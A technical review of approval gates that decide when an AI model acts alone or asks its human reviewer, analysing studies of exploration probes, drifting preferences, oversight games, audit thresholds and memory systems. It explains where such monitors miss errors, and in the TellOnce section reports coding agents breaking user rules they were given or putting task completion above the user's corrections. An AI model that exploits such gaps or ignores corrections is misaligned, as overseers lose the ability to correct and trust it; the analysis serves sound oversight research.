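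The pattern was similar for a physical robot that learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, before the teacher switched to a zigzag. The new method requested considerably more help than the method based on disagreement, and after retraining, the robot's zigzag was more distinct with the new method. Models trained on the same old demonstrations can agree and still all be out of date. Ruth's assistant has the same weakness if its stated confidence comes from a memory of her old decisions.

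One central assumption is that the chance of getting a label is known and never zero. A gate can satisfy this because it draws the random number. With no exploration, *p*ₜ would be zero for some decisions and the formula would fail. But the method also assumes that the human answers every question. If Ruth answers only 60% of probes, the real chance of a label is 9%, not 15%, and the correction is too small. If she tends to skip the difficult plans, the labels are also biased, and adjusting the rate won't remove the bias.

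The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over all decisions, including the ones Ruth makes. Suppose the gate asks her about 500 of 1,000 plans and keeps every possible answer for those, so it can't miss on them. If the overall miss rate is 10%, all 100 misses could fall among the 500 plans the assistant decides alone, and it would be wrong on 20% of them. A gate using this method would still need a separate accuracy record for the decisions the assistant makes alone.

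### When mistakes are irreversible

Regret and average miss rates let good decisions make up for bad ones, which makes little sense when one mistake could permanently destroy customer records. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through every decision without disaster. It multiplies the chances of avoiding disaster at each decision instead of adding up rewards. A 0.1% risk per decision leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster over 1,000 decisions. Raising that chance to 95% would require cutting the risk to about 0.005% per decision.

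"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. It proves that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking for help on a constant share of decisions or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, then over a long enough period the agent's rate of asking can approach zero and its chance of avoiding catastrophe can approach the mentor's own.

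The positive result assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy and that there is a reliable way to tell which situations are similar. Ruth violated the first assumption when she changed her mind about rollback steps. The second is hard to verify for written plans, because two plans for moving a database can differ only in the one line that deletes the data.

For an agent that must avoid even one disaster, the theorem supports asking when a situation is unlike those its mentor has already judged, rather than probing at random. The agent also needs the answer before it acts. Chernova and Veloso's distance test works this way, stopping a learner in unfamiliar states. None of the five checks in TeaParty's gate measures how much a plan differs from those Ruth has already answered, so the gate depends on the assistant's own confidence to recognise an unfamiliar danger.

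## Simulations of approval gates that learn

In a simulation, the designer sets the reviewer's preferences, changes them at a chosen moment and counts every false approval, including those a real gate would never record. Ou's *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* contains the simulation closest to Ruth's situation. Its gate learns from one supervisor's answers which actions a software agent may take alone. The gate has no staleness limit, random probes or accuracy check, so the simulation shows how well a good statistical model of the person can perform without them.

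### A model of one person's risk tolerance

Before the agent uses a tool, Ou's gate considers the tool, its arguments, the file or system it would affect and the surrounding task. Ou assumes that the supervisor has a hidden tolerance score *f* for each such combination and approves it with probability

Φ(*f*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *f*. She approves an action with a score of 0 half the time, one with a score of 1 about 84% of the time, and one with a score of −1 about 16% of the time.

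The gate can't observe these scores. It estimates them with a Gaussian process, a method for inferring a whole function from a few noisy observations. At first, its estimate for every action is the same wide bell curve. Each answer shifts and narrows the curve for that action and, to a lesser degree, the curves for similar actions. If Ruth refuses a command that deletes a database table, the gate also becomes more cautious about a command that empties one. The influence of one decision on another depends on the product

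(similarity of the actions) × (similarity of the circumstances) × exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/*L*).

Here *t* and *t*′ are the positions of the two decisions in the sequence, and *L* sets how slowly old answers fade.

If the estimate for an action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the predicted chance of approval is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). Greater uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50%. When μ is 2, for example, the prediction is 96% if σ is 0.5 and 81% if σ is 2. The gate allows an action if the prediction is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the prediction is below a lower threshold, and asks about anything in between, which Ou calls the ask band. With thresholds of 10% and 90%, it would allow the action at 96% and ask about the one at 81%. A tool with no history starts in the ask band, whereas TeaParty's gate can let a confident agent act alone in a new context.

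To see how an approval fades, suppose Ruth has approved an action once and the gate has no other evidence. If its starting estimate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the predicted chance that she would approve the same action again is

1/2 + arcsin(0.8*w*)/π,

where *w* is the time weight exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/*L*). With *L* set at 200 decisions, the approval loses its effect as follows.

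| Decisions since the approval | Weight | Predicted chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.37 | 60% |
| 400 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 600 | 0.05 | 51% |

### How the gate performed

Ou's simulated supervisor judged actions across 18 tools, 8 levels of target sensitivity and 7 kinds of task. It became more permissive as its trust in the agent grew, until an abrupt change at decision 750 reset that trust. While trust was low, the supervisor also tended to veto irreversible actions on sensitive targets. The gate was given risk attributes such as reversibility, but it had to infer this veto tendency and the changes in trust from the supervisor's answers.

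Ou simulated 1,500 decisions six times, each time with a different random seed. The gate learned during the first 560 decisions. Ou set its thresholds using the next 490 (the validation phase) and held them fixed for the last 450 (the test phase), while the gate kept learning. The comparison model learned about each tool separately.

| Measure | Shared evidence, validation | Shared evidence, test | Separate tools, validation | Separate tools, test |
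|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions decided alone | 68% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Accuracy on those actions | 97.3% | 99.7% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| False allows | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Sharing evidence made the gate far more accurate, but its rate of false allows in the validation phase was almost the same as the comparison model's. Most of the comparison model's extra errors must therefore have been blocks on actions the supervisor would have approved. Those blocks burden the user, but avoiding them doesn't show that sharing evidence prevents harmful approvals.

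The validation figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Ou chose the thresholds on the same decisions. The test figures avoid that problem, but the test phase began 300 decisions after the supervisor's trust changed, when the gate had had time to recover. Neither column separates out the errors made just after that change, which the three guards are meant to limit.

The gate's 98.7% accuracy on writing a file to a test directory should be interpreted with similar care. The comparison model scored 66.7% on the same task, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Six runs would give exactly those figures if the model was always right in four and always wrong in the other two.

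The gate's calibration error was 0.19, so its predictions missed the true approval probabilities by about 19 percentage points on average. It was mainly underconfident about actions unlike those it had seen, which leads to extra questions more than to false approvals. It asked about 32% of actions in validation and 36% in the test, above the 10% to 15% Ou expected. Ou's earlier blog post, *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (2026), credits that range to a framework from the vendor Galileo.

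Over the last 940 decisions, the gate asked an average of 508 questions, and a gate that always asks would have asked about 1.8 times as many. The reported ask rates account for only about 315 of the 508, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. If the other 190 or so were about actions on which the gate was already confident, its accuracy depended partly on labels that the ask band alone would not have supplied.

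### Asking only when unsure

The ask band sends doubtful decisions to the supervisor and determines which labels the gate learns from. Ou expected it to work well for both purposes, reasoning that the gate would learn most from questions whose answers were hardest to predict. To test its effect on learning, Ou compared it with asking the same number of questions about randomly chosen actions. The table shows how accurately each version predicted the supervisor's decisions.

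| Runs | Asking in the ask band | Asking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Six runs, with the change at decision 750 | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| Five further runs, with the change | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Five further runs, without the change | 80.6% | 83.9% |

Ou's explanation is that once the gate becomes confident about a region (a group of similar actions), that region leaves the ask band and the gate stops asking about it. A gate already confident about Ruth's database moves would miss her new rollback requirement while it asked about unfamiliar tools and borderline requests. If the gate asked questions at random, it would ask about the moves in proportion to how often they occur.

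The ask band fell further behind when the supervisor's preferences never changed, so missing a change can't be the whole explanation. A gate can also become confident too early if its first few labels on some kind of action happen to be misleading, as in Saketos and colleagues' analysis.

The ask band may also lead to unnecessary questions. Ou's supervisor approves an action at random with probability Φ(*f*), so if the action's score *f* is near 0, she approves it about half the time, however often the gate asks. Such an action can stay in the ask band permanently, even after the gate has nothing left to learn about it.

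More questions of the same kind might not correct the problem. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice between image classifiers. If the labelled cases favour the worse classifier strongly enough, each extra label makes that classifier more likely to be chosen. Suppose one way of predicting Ruth's answers is 2 percentage points more accurate than another overall, but 1 point less accurate on the plans she sees. If the difference on a single plan has a standard deviation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 58% chance of choosing the worse method after 100 labels and a 98% chance after 10,000.

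#### Why fading is not enough

The time-decay term was supposed to deal with changing preferences, but it only reduces the weight of old labels. If Ruth approved 40 database moves last month, the decay makes those approvals weaker evidence without giving the gate any evidence that she would now reject the next one.

Fading can lead to a question indirectly, because as the evidence weakens, the prediction returns to its starting point, which lies in the ask band. Suppose a group of recent approvals leaves the gate with an estimate of mean 2.5 and variance 0.5, which gives a prediction of 98%. With the starting estimate used above, an *L* of 200 and no further labels, the prediction would fall below 90% after about 38 decisions, and the gate would ask again. With an *L* of 2,000, that would take about 380 decisions. Ou's statement that the gate never asks about such a region again is therefore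 too strong for a gate whose evidence fades completely, though it can be true for the length of a project.

Used this way, fading acts as a soft staleness limit, but fresh labels on similar actions can delay the question. If she keeps approving moves of test databases, the gate's confidence may stay high for customer databases, even though her standards for those have risen. A short *L* would trigger questions sooner, but it would also discard labels that are still correct, leading to more questions everywhere.

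#### How much the comparison can support

The differences are small and there were few runs. In the main comparison, the standard deviations across the six runs were 2.2 points for the ask band and 4.2 for random questions. If the runs are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the ask band's effect ranges from about 6 points worse to about 3 points better. Ou gives no spread for the further runs and relies on random questions doing better both with and without the change. If the methods were equally good, random questions would do better both times by chance one time in four. Reliably detecting a difference of 1.9 points would take about 50 runs of each method, which is feasible in a simulation.

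The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that asking only about uncertain actions teaches the gate faster, but it doesn't establish that random questions are better. It also doesn't justify replacing the ask band, because a gate that asked only at random would let through most of the plans whose approval was uncertain. TeaParty's design uses both kinds of question, a combination Ou did not test.

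As a remedy, Ou proposes choosing questions by how much the gate would learn from the answer, but leaves this for later work. One such rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), selects actions for which models that fit the existing labels make conflicting predictions, and so avoids actions on which the supervisor is simply inconsistent. Ou would add a forgetting term so that uncertainty rises again as labels age.

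Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support for choosing questions by disagreement. In a replay of 816 batches of images, their controller used three labels per batch to decide whether to replace the current classifier with an alternative. Labelling the images on which the two classifiers' predictions differed most raised accuracy on the remaining images by 1.79 points, compared with 0.94 for images chosen at random. But disagreement is useful only if the model includes an explanation in which Ruth changes her mind. If every explanation predicts approval, a disagreement rule won't trigger a question, though random probing still might.

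### The Oversight Game

Ou's supervisor answers every request from the gate. In the model in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the human also decides when to pay attention. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so a human who oversees can't stop an agent that plays.

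Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that when one player alone changes strategy, a single shared score, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's expected reward. The second, the "ask-burden" condition, is that any part of the human's reward not captured by the potential doesn't fall when the agent stops asking.

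If the agent gains by playing, the potential must have risen by the same amount. The human's reward changes by that rise plus the change in the left-out part. Neither is negative, which proves that the human's reward does not fall when the agent gains by playing.

Both conditions are most simply met by giving the agent and the human the same reward, and the result then follows almost automatically. In the experiments, this reward subtracts points for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. Someone must therefore specify in advance which actions are unsafe, but Ruth's assistant is trying to learn that from her answers. The ask-burden condition can also fail for probes if the shared reward omits their benefit to Ruth, which is that her answers improve later decisions.

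Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's private reward is at most κ per step and γ is the weight on the next step's reward, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). They tested this case in a small grid world where the agent had to cross terrain containing lava. With their κ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.99, the limit is 200, four times the penalty for entering the lava. The trained players avoided the lava completely, but the limit is too loose to explain this result.

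#### Training two language models to coordinate

For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark for assistants that use software tools. They had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a short sequence of steps, about two of which were risky. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. If the assistant never asks, its expected score is −32, because it will probably admit the wrong people or leave their access open. If it asks at every step, it scores about −18, because it loses 3 points for each question and another 3 for each act of oversight.

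Copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the agent and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. During training, the players chose 10% of their actions at random. The table shows averages over ten training runs, and the final results come from 30 scenarios that the models had not trained on.

| Choice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | About 85% | About 99% |
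| Human oversees at risky steps | About 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Human oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The models were cautious at risky steps from the start, probably because their instructions were to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or risky. Much of what they learned was to stop intervening at safe steps, though one of the ten agents still asked at 19% of them.

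The 10% of random choices served a different purpose from a 15% exploration rate at an approval gate. In training, the agent sometimes played where it would have asked, received a simulated penalty, and learned from it. It saw the consequences whether it asked or not, whereas Ruth's gate gets no label from a plan it lets through. The gate's probes only turn approvals into questions, because letting a doubtful plan through at random could do real damage. In the final tests, the models always took the action they rated best and did no further learning, so if the human had begun to object to a step that used to be safe, the agent would have carried on without asking.

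Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, keep the random checks running after deployment. Their system audits every decision whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-checks the rest with probability γ, which here works like an exploration rate. It aims to let no more than a share α of the AI's errors escape review. When an audit finds an error, the threshold moves by

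η × (1 − π − α)/π,

where η is a step size and π is the chance that the decision had of being audited. With α at 10% and γ at 15%, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 5η, while an error found below the threshold, where π is 1, lowers it by 0.1η. One confident mistake therefore outweighs 50 mistakes that the system was already going to catch.

After *n* errors, the expected share that escapes is within (1/η + 1/γ)/*n* of α. With η at 0.05, getting within 5 percentage points of α takes about 533 errors, or about a year if Ruth's assistant were wrong on 5% of her 200 plans a week. The guarantee holds even if the pattern of errors changes, including when preferences drift, but it assumes that the auditor catches every error. The method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), which allows the experts to change, similarly needs an exploration rate above zero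 whenever the system gets feedback only on the option it chose.

### What a synthetic reviewer cannot show

A simulated reviewer behaves as its designer specified, which is often how the gate assumes reviewers behave. Ou's supervisor answers according to the same formula, Φ(*f*), that the gate uses to interpret her answers. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a simulation of language-model agents that pass difficult queries to a stronger model, acknowledges that its assumptions hold by construction and presents the study as a check that the method behaves as the theory predicts. Such a check can expose a flaw, as Ou's comparison may have done, but passing it doesn't show that real reviewers fit the model.

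In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) directly compared simulated and real answers, which is rare. They trained a system to classify images or pass them to an expert whose accuracy changed over a sequence of 50 images. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For these simulated experts, the system's accuracy rose by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points when it used the time in the sequence and the expert's past results. When Mou and colleagues replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

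The synthetic experts were therefore a good substitute for the real ones on that task. But the images' correct labels stayed the same while the expert's accuracy changed, whereas the correct answer changes when Ruth begins to require a rollback step. The system also learned most of the pattern of drift in advance, so withholding all feedback about the expert reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A gate can't be expected to predict when Ruth will change her mind. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely consults its expert can't detect when the expert recovers. They suggest consulting the expert occasionally, but did not test this.

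Replayed answers also can't react to the system that asks for them. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained on simulated users later worked with real participants, who answered fewer of its questions. The simulation included impatience, but not in a way that captured this pattern. The paper suggests that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. Ou's supervisor, by contrast, answers her five-hundredth question as she would have if it had been her first. A simulation like that can count the questions a gate saves, but it can't show whether asking fewer questions would make her read the remaining ones more carefully.

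Using a language model as the reviewer doesn't solve this. In the Oversight Game, both players started from the same model and received almost the same description of each step, so they were likely to recognise and miss the same dangers. Their near-perfect coordination is weak evidence that an agent would ask when a particular person wanted it to.

The designer of a simulation also chooses when the supervisor's preferences drift, and this timing affects the best exploration rate. In Ou's simulation, the supervisor's preferences changed abruptly, once, halfway through 1,500 decisions. Ou found no public dataset that follows one supervisor's decisions on individual actions as their tolerance changes.

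## Experiments with language-model agents when preferences change

Without such a dataset, experimenters can give a language model a written list of preferences, have it play the user, and replace the list partway through. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare questions asked before an action with corrections given after it. Ruth's gate relies mostly on questions beforehand, because she doesn't normally see the plans her assistant approves alone.

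### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

In this experiment, an agent called PAHF keeps short notes about each user, such as their favourite drink. When a request is unclear and no note settles it, the agent can ask one question before it acts. If it then does the wrong thing, the user explains what they wanted, and the agent adds a note or rewrites the most similar one.

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on two kinds of task. In the household tasks, the agent chose what to fetch or where to put an item for 40 simulated users, whose preferences depended on the circumstances. One user normally drank black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping tasks, the agent chose one of three products, or none, for 20 simulated users. A product was acceptable only if every feature suited the user, and many wrong options had only one unacceptable feature.

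The test had four phases:

1. The agent starts with no notes and works through a set of tasks several times, with feedback.
2. It faces new tasks without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent repeats the tasks from phase 1 with feedback. The user who wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wants an energy drink.
4. The agent again faces new tasks without feedback, and the new preferences determine the right answers.

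GPT-4o ran the agent and played the users, but a fixed program judged the purchases. The table shows the share of tasks each version of the agent got right in phases 2 and 4.

| Version of the agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
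| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up worse than one with no memory. In phase 3 it was repeatedly wrong but rarely asked anything, because its notes seemed to answer every request. After one simulated user had switched from herbal tea to coffee, the agent found its note about herbal tea, treated the request as clear and fetched the tea. Ou's simulated gate similarly stopped asking about actions it was confident about.

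In both domains, the questions-only agent fell further behind the agent with both kinds of feedback after preferences changed. The gap roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 percentage points on household tasks and from 7 to 14 on shopping. This gap is a better measure than the questions-only agent's own improvement on shopping, from 34.4% to 56.0%, because the other two agents with memory improved even more. Something besides recovery from the change therefore probably helped all three.

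With a newer model, GPT-4.1, as the agent, the questions-only version still became much less accurate after preferences changed. It got 52.8% of household tasks right before the change and 35.1% after it. The version with both kinds of feedback fell from 82.3% to 78.8%.

The agent's instructions may explain part of this failure. They tell it to search its memory when a task involves personal preferences and to ask when information is missing. One worked example shows it acting on a remembered favourite drink without checking. The paper's description of the notes doesn't mention dates, so the agent had little reason to suspect that a note was old. The experiment shows that an agent told to trust its notes will keep using outdated ones, but not how the same model would behave if it knew each note's age and was told to doubt old ones.

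#### What random probes would add

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent can't track a changing user if it gets no feedback on decisions that seem clear. Suppose Ruth will change her mind once during the next 1,000 plans, and the change is equally likely to come at any point. At plan *t*, the chance that she has already changed is *t*/1000. With no evidence of when she changed, the assistant's best strategy is to use her old preference for the first half and her new one for the second. Its chance of being wrong rises from 0 to one half and then falls back to 0. It averages one quarter, which means about 250 mistakes. If Ruth corrected every mistake and one correction was enough, the assistant would make only one mistake.

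The proof covers agents that ask only about unclear requests, so it doesn't apply to random probes. At a 15% exploration rate, the assistant would decide an average of 5.7 plans alone (0.85/0.15) between Ruth's change of mind and the next probe. If one answer were enough to correct it, it would make about six mistakes instead of 250, and Ruth would read 15% of the plans instead of all of them.

The experiment did not include probes or a staleness limit, so it tests the learning that an approval gate depends on and not the safeguards. Liang and colleagues have published their code. A natural next experiment would give the questions-only agent a 15% exploration rate in phase 3 and measure how much of the gap this closes.

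The simulated users also made the change easy to learn. They corrected every mistake, and some told the agent outright what they used to prefer and what they now preferred. Ruth, by contrast, might only write "add a rollback step", and her assistant would have to work out whether she meant just this plan or every later database move too.

### Exploring alternatives and relying on old counts

An agent that gets feedback after every action can still adapt slowly if it gives too much weight to past successes. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, studied an agent that chose software tools for 50 simulated users. The agent had six tools to choose from in each of ten subject areas, such as travel and finance. Most requests didn't say which tool to use, so the agent had to learn each user's favourites. After every choice, the user indicated whether it was right.

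In their design, the language model identifies the subject area, and a small program then picks a tool from the user's record. The language model can override that choice only if the request names a specific tool. One version of the program picks the tool with the highest success rate so far. The other also gives a bonus to tools it has rarely tried. If every request looked the same, a tool with *S* successes in *n* tries would score

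*S*/(*n* + 1) + 1/√(*n* + 1).

Suppose a user's favourite tool has worked 20 times in 20, and a second tool failed the one time the agent tried it. Their scores are 1.17 and 0.71. If the user switches to the second tool, the first one fails each time, and after 16 failures its score drops to 0.70. The agent then tries the second tool again and discovers the change. The version that compares only success rates would still have 20 successes in 36 for the first tool and 0 in 1 for the second, so it would never switch.

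Gan and colleagues ran 500 requests per user under four conditions. The feedback was always correct, wrong 20% of the time, missing half the time, or correct but with the users' preferences redrawn after request 250. The table shows accuracy on new requests at the end, with the language model's override in place for both programs. All the figures are low because each user's choice of tool varied at random between requests, so even an agent that knew each user's favourites would often have been wrong.

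| How the agent chose | Correct feedback | 20% wrong | Half missing | Preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no memory | 23.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 24.5% |
| Language model shown its full success record | 32.6% | 27.9% | 30.9% | 29.4% |
| Program using success rates | 42.2% | 36.7% | 42.8% | 29.6% |
| Program that also explored | 45.6% | 37.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% |

After the change in preferences, the program that explored regained 91% of its normal accuracy, while the one that relied on success rates lost almost a third of its normal accuracy. Over the whole run, the change added about 42 wrong choices per user for each program, so exploration didn't reduce the number of errors the change caused. Its benefit was that the exploring program had largely recovered by the end. Gan and colleagues give no spread for these runs, so small differences in the table may be due to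 chance.

In this experiment, "exploration" means trying a different tool, which would not help at Ruth's gate. The program moves away from the old tool because the user reports each failure, but Ruth can't report failures in plans she never sees. The experiment supports giving less weight to old successes once new answers arrive, but it doesn't test how a gate should get those answers.

#### Wrong answers and missing answers

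Wrong feedback did more harm than missing feedback, for a reason that also affects the accuracy check. If a share *p* of the user's signals is reversed, a tool with a true success rate *q* appears to succeed at a rate of

*p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

When 20% of signals are wrong, the measured differences between tools shrink to 60% of their real size, so the agent needs roughly 2.8 times as many signals to detect them. When half the signals are missing, it needs only twice as many requests. By the same formula, if Ruth carelessly gave the opposite of her real view on a fifth of her questions, an assistant that predicted her real view perfectly would match only 80% of her answers and fail TeaParty's 85% threshold.

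Missing answers did little damage because they were missing at random, unlike the answers that an approval gate lacks.

#### Errors in sorting decisions by subject

The two program-based designs did better than the other methods in all ten subject areas, so their overall advantage didn't come from a few easy ones. But every method depended on the language model to assign requests to the right area. GPT-5.2 did this correctly 94.5% of the time overall, but only 82.4% of the time in education and 72.4% in online commerce. The commerce and finance tools overlapped, since both sets included ways to look up cryptocurrency prices.

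A gate that keeps a separate accuracy record for each context has the same risk. If it classifies a database move as web-page work, the assistant can act alone based on its web-page record, and any answer from Ruth goes into the wrong record. A plan that changes both a web page and a database should therefore have to pass the check in both contexts.

#### Why the check should run outside the language model

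With correct feedback, a program that chose the tool with the highest success rate was right 33.5% of the time alone, about the same as the language model that saw its full success record. The program reached 42.2% only when the language model could override it for requests that named a tool. The best results came when the program tracked success rates and the language model interpreted the wording of requests. This division of labour suits an approval gate, where ordinary code can apply the accuracy check and overrule the assistant. An assistant that was only shown the record might not act on it.

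A record of past results can also lead a language model to overlook clear evidence in the current request. In a further test, each ordinary request described the right tool's abilities closely enough to identify it. The model with no memory chose correctly 93.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the model that saw its success record. Ruth's assistant could make a similar mistake if it gave 40 earlier approvals of database moves more weight than the missing rollback step in the plan it was reading.

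### A critic that asks when accuracy drops

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, tested a close relative of the accuracy check. Their system, CLIPR, interviews the user and writes a numbered list of rules, for example that drinks should always be cold. It uses the rules to make decisions, and a component called the critic monitors the results in batches:

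1. The critic compares the latest batch's accuracy with the average and spread of all batches so far.
2. If accuracy is unusually low, a language model decides whether the failures are worth investigating.
3. If they are, the critic can ask the user a question and propose new rules.
4. CLIPR adopts the new rules only if they are at least as accurate as the current ones on decisions the user has already judged.

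With μ as the average batch accuracy, σ as the standard deviation and *a* as the latest batch's accuracy, the first test is

μ − *a* > α*σ*.

Hyk and Saisubramanian mostly set α at 1.5, so the critic reacts when a batch scores more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average. Suppose the batches score 90%, 90%, 80%, 90% and then 60%. The average is 82% and the standard deviation is 11.7 points, so a batch must fall more than 17.5 points below the average to trigger the critic. The last batch is 22 points below and does trigger it.

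This test can miss a slow decline in accuracy, because the decline lowers the average and widens the spread. In the published algorithm, the critic always examines the first batch. If accuracy then fell by 10 points per batch, from 90% to 40% over six batches, the test would not trigger another examination. TeaParty's fixed threshold would stop the same agent after the third batch, when its overall accuracy had fallen to 80%.

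Comparing an agent with its own past performance has an advantage on tasks where mistakes are common. CLIPR averaged 47.8% accuracy on a set of tidying tasks, and a fixed threshold of 85% would have sent every one of them to the user. The critic asks the user only when performance is worse than usual. That may suit a robot putting away dishes, but an approval gate should not let an assistant act alone just because its error rate hasn't risen. Ruth's gate would be safer with a fixed minimum accuracy and an alarm for sudden drops.

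The critic is also a weaker safeguard because the second step relies on a language model. The model receives only the batch's overall accuracy and can end the check there, so even a large drop in accuracy may not lead to a question.

#### How the rule check handles bad answers

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the fourth step by having a simulated user contradict its real preferences whenever the critic asked a question. Across three sets of tasks, CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 rule changes that followed from these misleading answers and accepted the other eight. Compared with a version that accepted every change, this raised accuracy by 6.0 points on kitchen requests, 1.8 on tidying and 11.1 on fetching objects.

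The same check could block a correct rule change after a user changes their mind. Suppose Ruth's record holds 20 old approvals of database moves without a rollback step, 30 answers about other plans, and 5 recent rejections of moves without the step. Her old rules fit 50 of the 55 answers. A new rule requiring the step fits only 35, so the check would reject it. The rule could pass only after she had rejected 20 such moves, as many as she had approved. Testing new rules only on recent answers would avoid this, but one careless answer would then have more influence.

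Hyk and Saisubramanian designed CLIPR to repair mistakes in its first interview, and they assume that preferences stay the same. They also assume that the user accepts or corrects every decision, which gives the critic far more labels than an approval gate would have. In one test that resembles a change of mind, CLIPR started with rules opposite to the user's preferences and recovered enough to do significantly better than a version without the critic. But it had no history of success under the old rules, and such a history makes drift hard to detect.

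#### Results with real participants

CLIPR is one of the few systems of this kind that researchers have tested with real users. Thirty people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences, and the system then made choices in 55 situations. The comparison systems were GATE, which rereads the whole interview before each decision, and CIPHER, which learns continually from corrections.

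| Situations | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples used in the interview | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Different from those examples | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR was clearly better in familiar situations, but its lead over GATE in unfamiliar ones was too small to distinguish from chance. All but one participant agreed that its rules accurately represented their preferences.

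This is evidence that a short interview can produce useful rules, but not that the critic works with real people, because the study compared complete systems and had no group that used CLIPR without its critic. Hyk and Saisubramanian also held preferences fixed so that changes of mind wouldn't affect the comparison. Only the simulations tested the critic separately, and none of them changed a user's preferences partway through.

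### Whether one correction changes later decisions

Even an up-to-date memory helps only if the agent acts on it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 32 long transcripts from one person's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which an agent acted against a correction from the user. They used these cases to build 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed temporary files before finishing. They left the relevant preference out of each task description and gave six language models different kinds of access to the user's past corrections.

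| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that retrieves related memories | 42.5% |
| All the user's rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents broke almost half of the applicable rules even when they had been given those rules. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Checking the work against the rules raised compliance by 16 points compared with only supplying the same rules as text. The corrections came from a real user, but all 29 checks reflect that one person's habits, and he or she took no part in the new tests.

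For Ruth's gate, evidence that the assistant will reject plans without rollback steps has to come from what it does with later plans, not from a note in its memory that she requires those steps. A useful test after each correction would be to run the assistant on a few old plans that the correction should affect and see whether its answers change. This would take no extra attention from Ruth.

#### How TellOnce turns corrections into checks

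Zhou and colleagues propose TellOnce, a system that decides whether a correction should apply beyond the current task and, if so, where. It then writes a rule and, if possible, a check for it. Before using a check, the system generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate language-model call, which isn't given the intended answers, labels the examples. The system activates the check only if the labels and the check's results all agree. When the agent later breaks a rule, the system can block the action or request a revision. If there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the agent followed the rule, the system records the result as unknown, not as compliance.

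In the main experiments, three simulated users corrected the agent on one set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze its memory and tested the agent on new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from two test collections. ClawArena places agents in changing information environments, and the MemoryArena tasks involve travel planning. PGMem was the strongest competing memory system. The table shows the share of answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences.

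| Model and tasks | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
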